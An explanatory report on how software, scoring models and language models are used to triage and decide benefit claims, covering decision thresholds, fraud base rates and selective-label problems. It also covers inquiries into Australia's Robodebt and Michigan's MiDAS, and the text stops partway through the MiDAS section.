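# AI in the triage and decision of high-volume claims, and how its errors are detected and appealed

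## What it means to triage and decide claims by machine

Benefit agencies, health insurers, online platforms and arbitration bodies all receive claims, which are requests for a benefit, a payment, coverage or a remedy, and must grant or refuse each one under a set of rules. Triage is sorting claims by priority, risk or difficulty before anyone decides them, and adjudication is deciding them by applying the rules to the facts. The US Social Security Administration alone receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). Many of these organizations now use software for parts of both triage and adjudication.

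People call nearly all of this software "AI", but definitions vary. The National Academy of Social Insurance, a nonpartisan body of experts, uses the term only for machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and notes that other writers also include simple algorithms. The wider definition is more practical for studying errors, because a claimant who loses her rent money is just as badly off whether the error came from a badly written rule or a neural network.

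### Why agencies automate

The pressure is clearest in unemployment insurance, which in the United States pays workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. State agencies run it under federal and state law. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that new claims early in the pandemic ran at 11 to 33 times the volume of the preceding three months. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 staff, but they had only 1,500.

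Hiring more staff gives only limited help. Official training for an adjudicator takes six to eight weeks, but real competence takes much longer, and one man at California's agency still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When California did hire, some tasks took two to five times as long because senior staff stopped to train the new hires. Nevada had similar trouble with appeals. The chief information officer of its employment department explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that a backlog of appeals needs specialists in the law, who are in limited supply.

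Meanwhile, the national share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%, and about 250,000 applicants early in the pandemic waited more than 70 days. Someone without wages who waits until the fourth month for a correct decision has already suffered much of the harm a wrong one would cause. Backlogs can also grow without a pandemic surge in claims. Pending initial disability claims at the Social Security Administration rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.216 million in July 2024, and the average wait rose from 110 days to 231. A single applicant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages.

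Human decisions can also be inconsistent. The share of disability appeals that individual judges granted once ranged from 10% to 90%, and differences in their caseloads are unlikely to explain a range that wide. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "benefits roulette" for systems where the outcome may depend more on who gets the file than on what is in it. Software can help reduce this variation. The National Academy of Social Insurance partly credits data analytics for judges becoming more consistent since then.

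The case for automation is serious but incomplete. The Academy traces the disability backlog to understaffing and turnover, which software cannot fix. The Century Foundation, a think tank, studied states that had modernized their unemployment systems and found that many paid claims faster afterwards, but that denial rates rose and the quality of decisions fell.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

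Suppose a care worker on the night shift quits her job and applies for unemployment benefits. On the form she mentions in passing that the shifts were short-staffed and felt unsafe. Her employer replies that she walked out after an argument about sleeping on duty.

When a worker claims unemployment benefits, the agency has to check whether she earned enough during a set earlier period. Software can extract her wage records and do the calculation. In Florida, for example, a worker's total earnings in that period must be at least one and a half times her earnings in her best quarter, so a worker who earned $3,000 in her best quarter needs $4,500 overall.

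Next the agency looks for reasons to doubt the claim. The Washington Employment Security Department's *When we have questions about your claim* lists the sources of such doubts: employers, the claimant's own answers, and state and federal databases. Iowa Workforce Development automatically treats a claim as protested if the claimant reports having quit or been fired, which may lead to a telephone interview. In Iowa, the care worker would face extra questions if she answered truthfully. This rule is a very simple form of triage. Other software orders the queue or flags claims for investigation. The Social Security Administration, for instance, uses predictive models to select disability applications for accelerated review.

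The next stage is fact-finding, which some agencies call "adjudication". The Oregon Employment Department's *Adjudication Explained* describes adjudication as a review or investigation. An adjudicator sends questions to both sides, reads the answers and may send more, which can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues built a tool for this step with Colorado's labor department. One language model suggests follow-up topics based on the two accounts, the adjudicator picks among them or adds others, and a second model drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. Good questions for the care worker would be what exactly was unsafe and whether she told her manager, since dangerous conditions can be good cause for quitting. If nobody asks, her claim looks like an ordinary resignation and she will probably lose.

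Failing to respond is also risky at this stage. Pennsylvania warns claimants that if they do not return the fact-finding form, it will decide based on the information it has. Iowa warns that missing the interview could lead to a denial. A questionnaire sent to an old address can therefore lead to a wrong result even when the software that sent it worked correctly.

An adjudicator then usually decides the claim, perhaps with a recommendation on the screen, but a computer can decide some narrow questions. According to Ho and colleagues, federal guidance from 2012 acknowledges that some states use only a claimant's typed answers to settle questions such as whether the claimant is available for work. The guidance's one condition is that the "facts must lead to only one conclusion". The care worker's claim, with two stories and several possible readings, fails that test. A federal letter of 2021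 reserves eligibility decisions for civil servants, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 guidance.

Either she or her employer can appeal, and an administrative law judge or, in Nevada, a referee then holds a hearing. In Utah, the judge may affirm, reverse or modify the decision, and the losing side has 30 days to take the case to an appeals board, according to the state's Department of Workforce Services. Some states are also bringing software into appeals. The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?* describes New Hampshire's plan to have bots compile appeal records, and Nevada has bought a tool that drafts the ruling.

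### Fixed rules, scores and language models

The kinds of software used at these points fail in different ways. With fixed rules, a person writes down a condition and its consequence. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can find out why. Florida's earnings formula works this way, and so do the bots that copy data between systems or assemble packets of documents, which agencies call robotic process automation. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, and if the author misread the law, every result contains the same error.

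To produce a statistical score, software finds which features of past claims were associated with approval, then uses them to give each new claim a number. Wisconsin used a scoring model built with Google on a backlog of 770,000 claims. The model drew on about four million claims that people had already decided, and its "confidence score" estimated how likely a claim was to deserve approval. It was used only on claims with a hold, where the agency could not immediately verify eligibility. It either removed the hold, which granted benefits, or left the claim for a person. Choosing the cut-off for such a score is a separate problem.

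Wisconsin's model learned which unemployment claims earlier adjudicators had approved, so it was misleading for the head of the state's unemployment division to say that the AI had taught itself all of the eligibility rules and "made no mistakes". During design, the agency measured accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with staff decisions. If staff habitually misjudged some type of claim, the model would repeat their errors and those errors would count as accurate predictions. The state's Legislative Audit Bureau put the weekly projected error rate at between 5.5% and 26.8% over six months of use, and criticized the agency for relying on its initial tests. The tool's contribution also looks smaller than the publicity implied, since a mid-range estimate by Ho and colleagues credits it with under a quarter of the holds that the state removed in that period.

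Language models generate text, so they can turn a rambling narrative into a summary, a list of questions or a draft decision, which neither rules nor scores can do. That text can be fluent but wrong. When Ho and colleagues put test questions to five states' generative chatbots, Florida's stated the earnings formula correctly but then concluded that $7,000 fell short of a $4,500 requirement, an error that a two-line rule would never make. Yet when the researchers insisted that being unhappy with one's boss was enough to qualify, none of the five agreed, and four pointed to the general rules and to exceptions such as unsafe conditions. Current models would rarely get the arithmetic wrong, but confident drafts containing wrong facts are a more persistent problem. Nevada's tool, for example, at times cited the wrong state law during testing.

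### When a person signs off

An automated decision takes effect without a person having examined the case. In an AI-assisted decision, a person decides after receiving a score, recommendation or draft from software. Colorado's question-drafting tool clearly assists human decisions. Michigan's fraud-detection system, which ran from 2013, was mostly automated, and its accusations generally took effect without human review. Wisconsin's system was automated when it released a hold and otherwise only sorted claims. Officials there correctly stressed that it never denied anyone, but no person examined the claims it approved.

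Nevada's unemployment appeals show how the line between assisting with a decision and making it can blur. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation promises that referees keep complete authority over appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the referee holds the hearing, the tool produces a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee must sign it. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours.

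In an easy case, the tool saves no time unless the review gets shorter, which puts pressure on reviewers to rush. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each draft gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. If 480 are waiting and the manager wants them cleared that day, the reviewer has one minute for each. A person still signs every ruling, and the software and policy haven't changed, but the decisions have become nearly automated. Nevada's contract requires only that staff judge the tool correct nine times in ten, so there could be many errors for a hurried referee to miss. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its strength depends on the setting, and the Colorado trial found little sign of it.

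The award entry also credits the tool with cutting turnaround by up to 75%. But accuracy problems had delayed the launch, which was still weeks away in March 2026, so that figure seems unlikely to describe routine use.

Some systems blur the line between triage and decision by design. Connecticut's bot for food-assistance renewals separates cases with changes from cases without, and workers need not check its work when it finds nothing to review. Federal officials nonetheless read the rules as requiring a worker to make the final decision on every case. Many workers distrusted the bot and redid its work, and the average time to a decision went up.

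### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

A wrongful denial is the refusal of a claim that should be granted under the rules. The claimant immediately goes without the money and has to work to get the error corrected. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the workers' advocacy group NELP, lists state agencies' misapplication of the law among the causes. A wrongful approval is the granting of a claim that the rules do not support. The fund and those who pay into it bear the cost, though an honest claimant may share it later if the agency demands the money back. Federal auditors estimated that fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic totaled $100 to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of the total paid.

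Efforts to prevent wrongful payments tend to cause wrongful refusals, and vice versa. California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's software had marked as potentially fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. In food assistance, federal law makes states with high payment error rates share the cost, while a state that persistently refuses eligible households pays no penalty. This gives administrators a financial reason to worry more about paying wrongly than about refusing wrongly.

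Some wrongful denials are never recorded. If a chatbot wrongly tells the care worker that she is ineligible and she does not file as a result, no agency has denied her anything, and American courts will generally not hold the government to the chatbot's bad advice.

### Repeated and scattered error

Human mistakes vary from one adjudicator to the next. One may be too strict with people who quit, another too lenient, and a third may read claims less carefully on Friday afternoons. A faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions. If it misclassifies one kind of medical resignation that appears in 1% of claims, then in a state with 200,000 claims a year, 2,000 people would get the same wrong decision.

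Such an error can also be easy to miss. Federal reviewers examine 60 to 100 determinations per state each quarter. A simple random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of those medical cases, and a sample of 60 has a 45% chance. A single bad case in a sample looks like an ordinary slip. But once somebody recognizes the pattern, one correction repairs the rule and a database search can find all 2,000 people, neither of which is possible for the errors of the person who skims on Fridays.

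The contrast is not absolute. A wrong training manual will make a whole office err in unison, and a language model may treat two near-identical files differently. New Hampshire stops its models from learning further once they go live, so that their behavior does not drift away from agency policy. Still, Michigan shows what repetition does at scale. The state sent fraud accusations to about 40,000 people in roughly two years, and later analysis found 93% of the system's fraud determinations wrong. (Counts differ: Magesh and colleagues give more than 20,000 false accusations.)

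### How errors come to light

An appeal exposes an error only if the claimant or the employer disputes the decision, and people who are paid in error rarely do. Quality review re-examines a sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained, as the US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy program does for unemployment denials. In an outside audit, the system is tested by people who do not run it, which is how Wisconsin's error rates became public. Litigation can compel the release of documents and the payment of money, but it is slow. In Michigan, over 8,000 people shared a $20 million settlement after nearly a decade in court. An official inquiry reconstructs how a mass failure happened and who knew about it, usually after the harm is done.

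Of these, quality review is the one an agency can run continuously and on its own initiative, but its staff are easily reassigned to other work. Amy Perez, who worked at Colorado's unemployment agency and the US Department of Labor, told The Century Foundation's panel that when claims next surge, states must resist moving their quality and monitoring teams into frontline work.

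## How scoring and sorting claims produces errors, in theory

Some errors come from bugs or misread law, but software that works as designed also makes errors because it handles claims whose validity is uncertain. How many errors it makes, and who they harm, depends largely on the confidence level required to decide a claim without a person.

### When to approve, deny or ask a person

Suppose that software gives each claim a probability p of being valid. A wrongful denial costs D, a wrongful approval costs A, and a review by a person who always gets the answer right costs r. An approval is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. A denial has an expected cost of pD. A review costs r whatever the answer turns out to be. The cheapest policy is therefore to

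- approve when (1 − p)A is at most r, which means that p is at least 1 − r/A
- deny when pD is at most r, which means that p is at most r/D
- send every other claim to a reviewer.

Let D be $2,000, since a family that wrongly loses a benefit may miss its rent, and let A be $500 and r $50. The agency should then approve claims with a p of 0.9 or more, deny those with a p of 0.025 or less, and review the rest. If the care worker's claim has a p of 0.6, approving it costs an expected $200 and denying it $1,200, so the agency should spend $50 to review it. Because D is four times A, software may approve a claim with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, but may deny one only if that chance is one in forty or lower. If a review cost more than $400, no claim would be worth reviewing, and the agency should approve every claim with a p above 0.2 and deny the rest.

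Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the two cut-offs are the same distance from 0.5. For example, if declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Yao's later theory of three-way decisions allows errors to differ in severity and yields exactly the cut-offs above. Derner (2026) applies this theory in *CATWAY* to instructions given to robots. In a related approach, learning to defer, software uses past cases to learn where reviewers do better than it does. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

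In Yao's version, the cost of a review can also vary by claim, which matters when reviews are slow. If a valid claimant loses $200 while waiting, a review costs 50 + 200p, and the cut-off for approval falls from 0.9 to about 0.64. The cut-off for denial hardly moves. So an agency with a long queue should approve more claims automatically than one that can review them the same day.

Reviewers are also scarce. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an agency with a fixed number of reviews should use them where the expected saving is largest. In the example, reviewing a claim scored 0.5 saves $200 and reviewing one scored 0.2 saves $350, so a manager who sends reviewers the claims scored closest to 0.5 is choosing the wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticizes standard learning to defer for ignoring limits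 on reviewer capacity. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, the method assigns that analyst every case.

### When the agency does not pay for wrongful denials

The claimant bears most of the $2,000 in the example. Suppose the agency bears only $100 of it, perhaps as staff time spent on an occasional appeal. Its cheapest cut-off for denial then rises from 0.025 to 0.5, and a claimant with an even chance of being entitled gets a refusal without anyone reading the file. If the agency bears less than about $56, it minimizes its own costs by reviewing nothing and denying every claim that scores below about 0.9. Both results hold even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

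California may be an example. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's fiscal adviser, estimated that improper denials withheld between $500 million and $1 billion a year from eligible unemployed workers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California unemployment program too focused on fraud, slow to pay benefits* (2022). The workers bore that loss, not the department that denied their claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) also found that the department had reported 705,000 disqualified claims to the legislature for a period in which it disqualified 3.4 million on one legal ground alone. An agency that undercounts its denials has little reason to reduce them, though the estimate does not separate the effect of incentives from that of clumsy procedure.

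Penalties for wrong payments also raise the cut-off for approval. If a penalty doubles A to $1,000, the cut-off rises to 0.95. More claims then go to review, and if D is also small, more are denied automatically.

### Wrong scores and wrong reviewers

Scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten claims scored 0.9 are valid. If only eight in ten are, each automatic approval has an expected cost of $100 instead of $50, and a review would have been cheaper. The same overconfidence is more expensive at the bottom of the scale. If one in ten claims scored 0.02 is valid, each automatic denial has an expected cost of $200, and 100 of every 1,000 denials are wrong instead of the 20 the agency expected.

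*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is past the cut-off, its exact value doesn't affect the decision, so some errors in a score don't matter. But the cut-off for denial is where calibration is hardest to check. Among 200 similar past claims, a 2% chance of validity would mean about four valid claims and a 4% chance about eight, and only the 2% chance justifies denying a claim without a review.

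Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicted when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a dangerous day caused 100 times the loss of a review. An estimator trained to spot the software's errors ranked risky cases slightly better than the software's own confidence, yet using it increased the daily loss by 36%. The estimator had to judge risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions when the decision depends on a cut-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class of item.

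Telling a language model the penalty for each mistake does not reliably correct its decisions. In the earlier studies that Derner reviews, stated penalties either barely changed how often models declined to answer or changed it in the right direction but too little. Asking the model the same question many times doesn't separate claims that each get ten identical answers. They all receive the same estimated probability, so all of them go to review if it is 0.88 and all are approved if it is 0.91. In Derner's tests with small models, two of six configurations that relied only on repeated answers never carried out a clear instruction.

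Some claims are hard because they resemble nothing in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes this novelty from ambiguity, where similar cases have different outcomes. The cut-offs deal well with ambiguity, but an unfamiliar claim can get a confident score that means nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore added a check that raises the estimated risk of any case too far from the training data. When they moved the software to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case for review, which is safe if the reviewers are good but leaves no decisions automated.

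Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right with probability a, a review costs r + (1 − a)(pD + (1 − p)A), according to Yu and colleagues' formula. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the agency should approve claims when p is at least about 0.62 and deny them when p is at most about 0.054, so fewer claims are worth reviewing. If reviewers are right less than about 56% of the time, no claims are worth reviewing.

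Yu and colleagues also show that reviewers improve overall accuracy only if they are more accurate than the software on the claims they receive, which tend to be the hard ones. Software that is right on 95% of all claims may be right on only 70% of the claims it passes on, so a reviewer who gets 80% of those right improves accuracy. The formula assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the right answer, but real errors often have a pattern. A reviewer who always follows the software's suggestion corrects no errors and adds $50 to the cost of each claim.

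### Why most flagged people can be honest

Because fraud is rare, a check that catches most fraudulent claims and flags few honest ones can still flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a check flags 90% of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 5% of the 98,000 honest ones. It flags 1,800 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about 73% of the flagged claims are honest. This happens because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

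The arithmetic is the same for a fixed rule, a statistical score or a language model. It also makes overall accuracy a poor measure, as *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes for fraud detection. Software that flagged none of these claims would be right in 98% of cases, while the check is right in 94.9%.

A flagged claim still has a 73% chance of being valid, so under the earlier rule it should be reviewed. Reviewing all 6,700 flagged claims costs $335,000. Denying them outright would cost honest claimants $9.8 million and stop no more fraud than a competent review would.

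The share of flagged people who are honest also depends on how common fraud is, even if the software stays the same. California's legislative analysts put fraud at likely less than 1% of unemployment claims historically, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California unemployment checks*. At 1%, about 85% of the people the example's check flags would be honest. If an organized attack pushed fraud to 20%, only 18% would be honest. An agency that tunes its check during a fraud wave and doesn't retune it afterwards will end up investigating mostly honest people.

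Published figures follow this pattern. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a British government algorithm had marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. The pattern was more extreme at the US Social Security Administration, which began screening telephone claims for fraud in 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reported that the screening found two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000. It flagged less than 1% of claims, but even a rate of 0.1% would have meant flagging about 110 claims to find those two. The check also delayed honest claimants, because the agency held telephone claims for three days to run it, and retirement claims took 25% longer to process.

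Leland Dudek, a senior adviser at the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. That number covered all direct deposit transactions, both online and by telephone, so it doesn't contradict the first number. A check may be worthwhile for changes of bank details but wasteful for new telephone claims. The agency soon dropped the three-day hold, as Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported, and a spokesperson told AARP that it would flag only the cases with the highest probability of fraud. A stricter cut-off flags fewer honest people but misses more frauds, though probably not many here, since there were only two likely frauds to find.

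### Learning from past decisions

The discussion so far assumes that someone can find out which claims were valid, but the decision itself often prevents this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that a card company discovers a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through. Feedback is one-sided when an organization learns about its errors mainly from one kind of decision. Researchers also use the term "selective labels" for data in which the true outcome is recorded only for cases decided in a particular way. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

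Suppose a model denies 1,000 claims a month from people who are paid in cash and have no payslips, and that 300 of these claims are valid. Twenty of the claimants appeal and win. The agency's records now contain 20 wrongful denials and 980 apparently correct ones. If its engineers train the next version on those records, they will train it as though 98% of the denials were correct, when only 70% were. Another year of data collected in the same way would increase confidence in the wrong figure. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a case in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant and every accepted applicant turns out well. The data then contain no sign that the model might be wrong about the others.

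Like Wisconsin's model, any software trained on past decisions learns to predict what officials did, whether or not they were right. If 80% of some type of claim is valid but officials have granted only 40%, the software will learn that such a claim has a 0.4 probability of being granted. Sending the doubtful claims to a reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer decides them the way past officials did.

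*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include everything the earlier deciders knew. It proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' judgment where experts decide consistently. This is sensible if they agree because the answer is clear, but it would backfire if they all learned from the same faulty manual.

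The more reliable remedy is to look at some of the cases that would otherwise stay hidden. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) traces this remedy to early work on "apple tasting", named for the fact that one learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. That work suggested randomly changing some negative predictions to positive ones, less often over time. An agency can apply the idea without paying doubtful claims by having people review a small random sample of its automatic denials. In the running example, denying a claim with a p of 0.02 has an expected cost of $40, and reviewing it costs $50. Each review therefore costs $10 more than the denial if the scores are right, but it may expose a serious error if they are wrong.

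*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) concludes that, in fraud detection, existing labels and current scores cannot guarantee anything useful about the error rate if unobserved outcomes can change without limit. A guarantee requires representative random audits and an explicit assumption about how much can change between the audit and the decisions it is meant to cover. Late labels can rule out automation that would otherwise be acceptable.

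### Moving claims up and down a queue

When a score changes only the order in which people examine claims, the same mistakes usually do less harm. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists among its AI uses a statistical model that does this, Quick Disability Determination, which moves likely approvals forward. Other statistical models on the list trigger extra scrutiny. One sends high-risk online claims for further review before staff take any other action, and another picks out people whose health has probably improved, so that the agency can re-examine whether they are still disabled. A wrong score from Quick Disability Determination causes delay, while a wrong score from these other two can make an honest person prove her case again. Extra scrutiny can also help claimants, since the agency uses another model to find decisions that are likely to be wrong, including denials.

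Quick Disability Determination uses a model to give each new application a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999, based only on the information captured electronically when the person applies. A high score means the applicant is probably disabled and medical evidence is readily available. The model selects high-scoring claims, which go through the same evaluation as all others, but sooner. In May 2010 it selected 8,946 of 245,382 applications, or 3.6%, and the agency decided most of those within 20 days, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012). Only 4% of the others got a decision that fast, and 28% waited more than 90 days.

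The cut-offs at that time reflected how much work each office could handle. Another 3,692 applicants had scores in the same range as the selected ones but stayed in the ordinary queue, in some cases only because a different office had their file. The agency switched to uniform national cut-offs in December 2011. It can still overlook priority claims after selecting them. An inspector general's audit of 180 priority claims found that the agency had identified and processed 96% as priorities, but its monitoring missed the rest, which waited longer, according to Government Executive's *Lack of timeframes and follow-ups led Social Security to delay some priority* (2024).

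A model for disability appeals shows how a poor estimate can still produce a useful order. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes software that used basic case data to estimate each claimant's chance of winning benefits. Staff generally worked on the likely winners first, and adjudicators did not see the predictions, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5 to 3%. The chapter does not explain which cases that rate covers. Out of 10,000 cases, the model would have marked 1,000 when only 250 to 300 ended in a full award. Granting benefits automatically to everyone it marked would have meant at least 700 wrongful approvals, but officials found it useful for ordering the queue because likely awards still moved forward.

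Moving some claims forward in a queue delays the rest. If 1,000 claims are waiting, staff decide ten a day, and the agency moves the last 50 to the front, each of those 50 claimants waits 95 fewer days and each of the other 950 waits five more. The days saved and the days added both total 4,750, so the average wait doesn't change. But claimants who are entitled to benefits go without money while they wait, whereas those who aren't entitled are mostly waiting for a denial. A triage model that distinguishes the two groups therefore reduces hardship by putting entitled claimants first.

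People with valid claims and low scores lose the most. A model that favors readily available medical evidence will tend to pass over applicants who have little of it. Reasons for thin records include having no insurance, being homeless, or living in an area with few medical facilities, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. These applicants may be as disabled as those whose claims are decided sooner. They can also die before receiving a final disability decision, as nearly 110,000 people did between 2008 and 2019, according to Glaze and colleagues.

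How much priority cases delay everyone else depends on the length of the queue and the share of claims that jump it. A claimant with 1,000 cases ahead of her waits 100 days at ten decisions a day. If a steady flow of new priority cases takes up 5% of the staff's capacity, she waits about 105 days, and if it takes up half, she waits 200. Social Security's fast track is small, and its queue has been shrinking. Pending disability claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), and the agency reports in *Celebrating 70 Years of Disability* (2026) that initial decisions now arrive 40 days faster than in January 2025. When a priority group is large, an agency can limit the delay by moving any claim that has waited longer than a set time to the front, whatever its score.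 Without this rule, a claim at the bottom of a growing queue may never reach a person, and the claimant would find that hard to distinguish from a denial.

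## Inquiry reports on mass errors in automated benefit systems

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies used software to look for benefit overpayments and wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have since uncovered how the systems worked, who knew about the errors and how long the agencies took to act. The systems reviewed payments that people had already received and mostly spent, so an error put them in debt.

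### Robodebt's false debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that the government set up in August 2022. She found that the scheme's main method, income averaging, was inaccurate and broke the law on how to calculate income.

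The software applied a fixed rule. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The scheme used these figures to calculate fortnightly earnings and issued debt notices automatically, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In effect, it divided a year's pay by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

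Suppose, in simplified figures, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $600 in each, or $7,800 in total. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income is entitled to

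600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175.

The software calculates that she was overpaid by $425 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,525. She owes nothing, but averaging has assigned half of her wages to months when she earned none.

Averaging gives the right total for someone whose pay never changes. It also does so for someone who claims all year and whose earnings vary only between $150 and $1,350 a fortnight, the range in which the benefit shrinks steadily. But people who claim unemployment benefits often have work that starts and stops. Averaging can also miscalculate a real debt. If the shop worker had hidden her job and claimed $600 a fortnight all year, she would owe $7,800, but the software would demand $11,050.

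Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. Some went without food, and several died by suicide while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

The department received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. In January and February 2015, another department raised the need for a change in the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and Holmes found it misleading. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of her report, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The Federal Court found it unlawful that year.

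### Why winning at the tribunal changed nothing for others

Robodebt's victims could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten told parliament as the responsible minister that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016 onwards. The scheme continued for about three years after the first of those decisions.

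Each ruling settled one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish rulings from its first tier. When the department lost, it neither stopped averaging nor appealed to the second tier, where the case would have become public. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaging in 2017, and the department let his decisions stand but kept using the method on everyone else. Holmes concluded that by not appealing, the department had shielded the government from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

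A department can have a financial incentive not to appeal when it loses at a tribunal. Suppose 1,000 people receive false debts of $2,000 each, and ten of them win at the tribunal. If the department accepts those ten losses, it gives up $20,000 and can still collect $1.98 million. If it appeals and loses in public, it may have to give up the whole $2 million. A high overturn rate therefore puts no pressure on an agency that can accept its losses one at a time.

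A manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read one of the key rulings, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had about 400 people, so that is about 33 decisions per person per year. The department needed only a count of how often the tribunal had rejected the same calculation, which one clerk could have kept.

Several of Holmes's recommendations would make it harder for officials to ignore relevant tribunal rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56, at least in principle. Two years after her report, the welfare organization ACOSS complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (Open Forum) that the government had not carried out all of them.

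Robodebt victims reached a settlement with the government in 2020. The New Daily (2023) valued it at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and canceled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Lawyers reopened the agreement because it did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 people. That is an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

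The government plans to make the payments before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Some people won their tribunal cases in 2016, ten years earlier. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a law in September exempting the payments from tax and from the income tests for other benefits. Without the exemption, some people might have lost benefits because of the compensation.

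### MiDAS and its automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether unemployed workers qualified for benefits and whether people who had already received them had committed fraud. It also worked by fixed rules. The federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against the system's developers and agency staff, sets out the workers' account. When a worker's answers did not match other records, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire, and if she did not reply within ten days, it found that she had knowingly lied.

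Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they returned to work. MiDAS treated the lack of a reply as evidence of fraud, although it more likely meant that they no longer needed unemployment benefits.

The system also averaged earnings, but over a quarter instead of a year. A worker who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the next seven weeks. If she truthfully reported no income for those weeks, her answers would look false.

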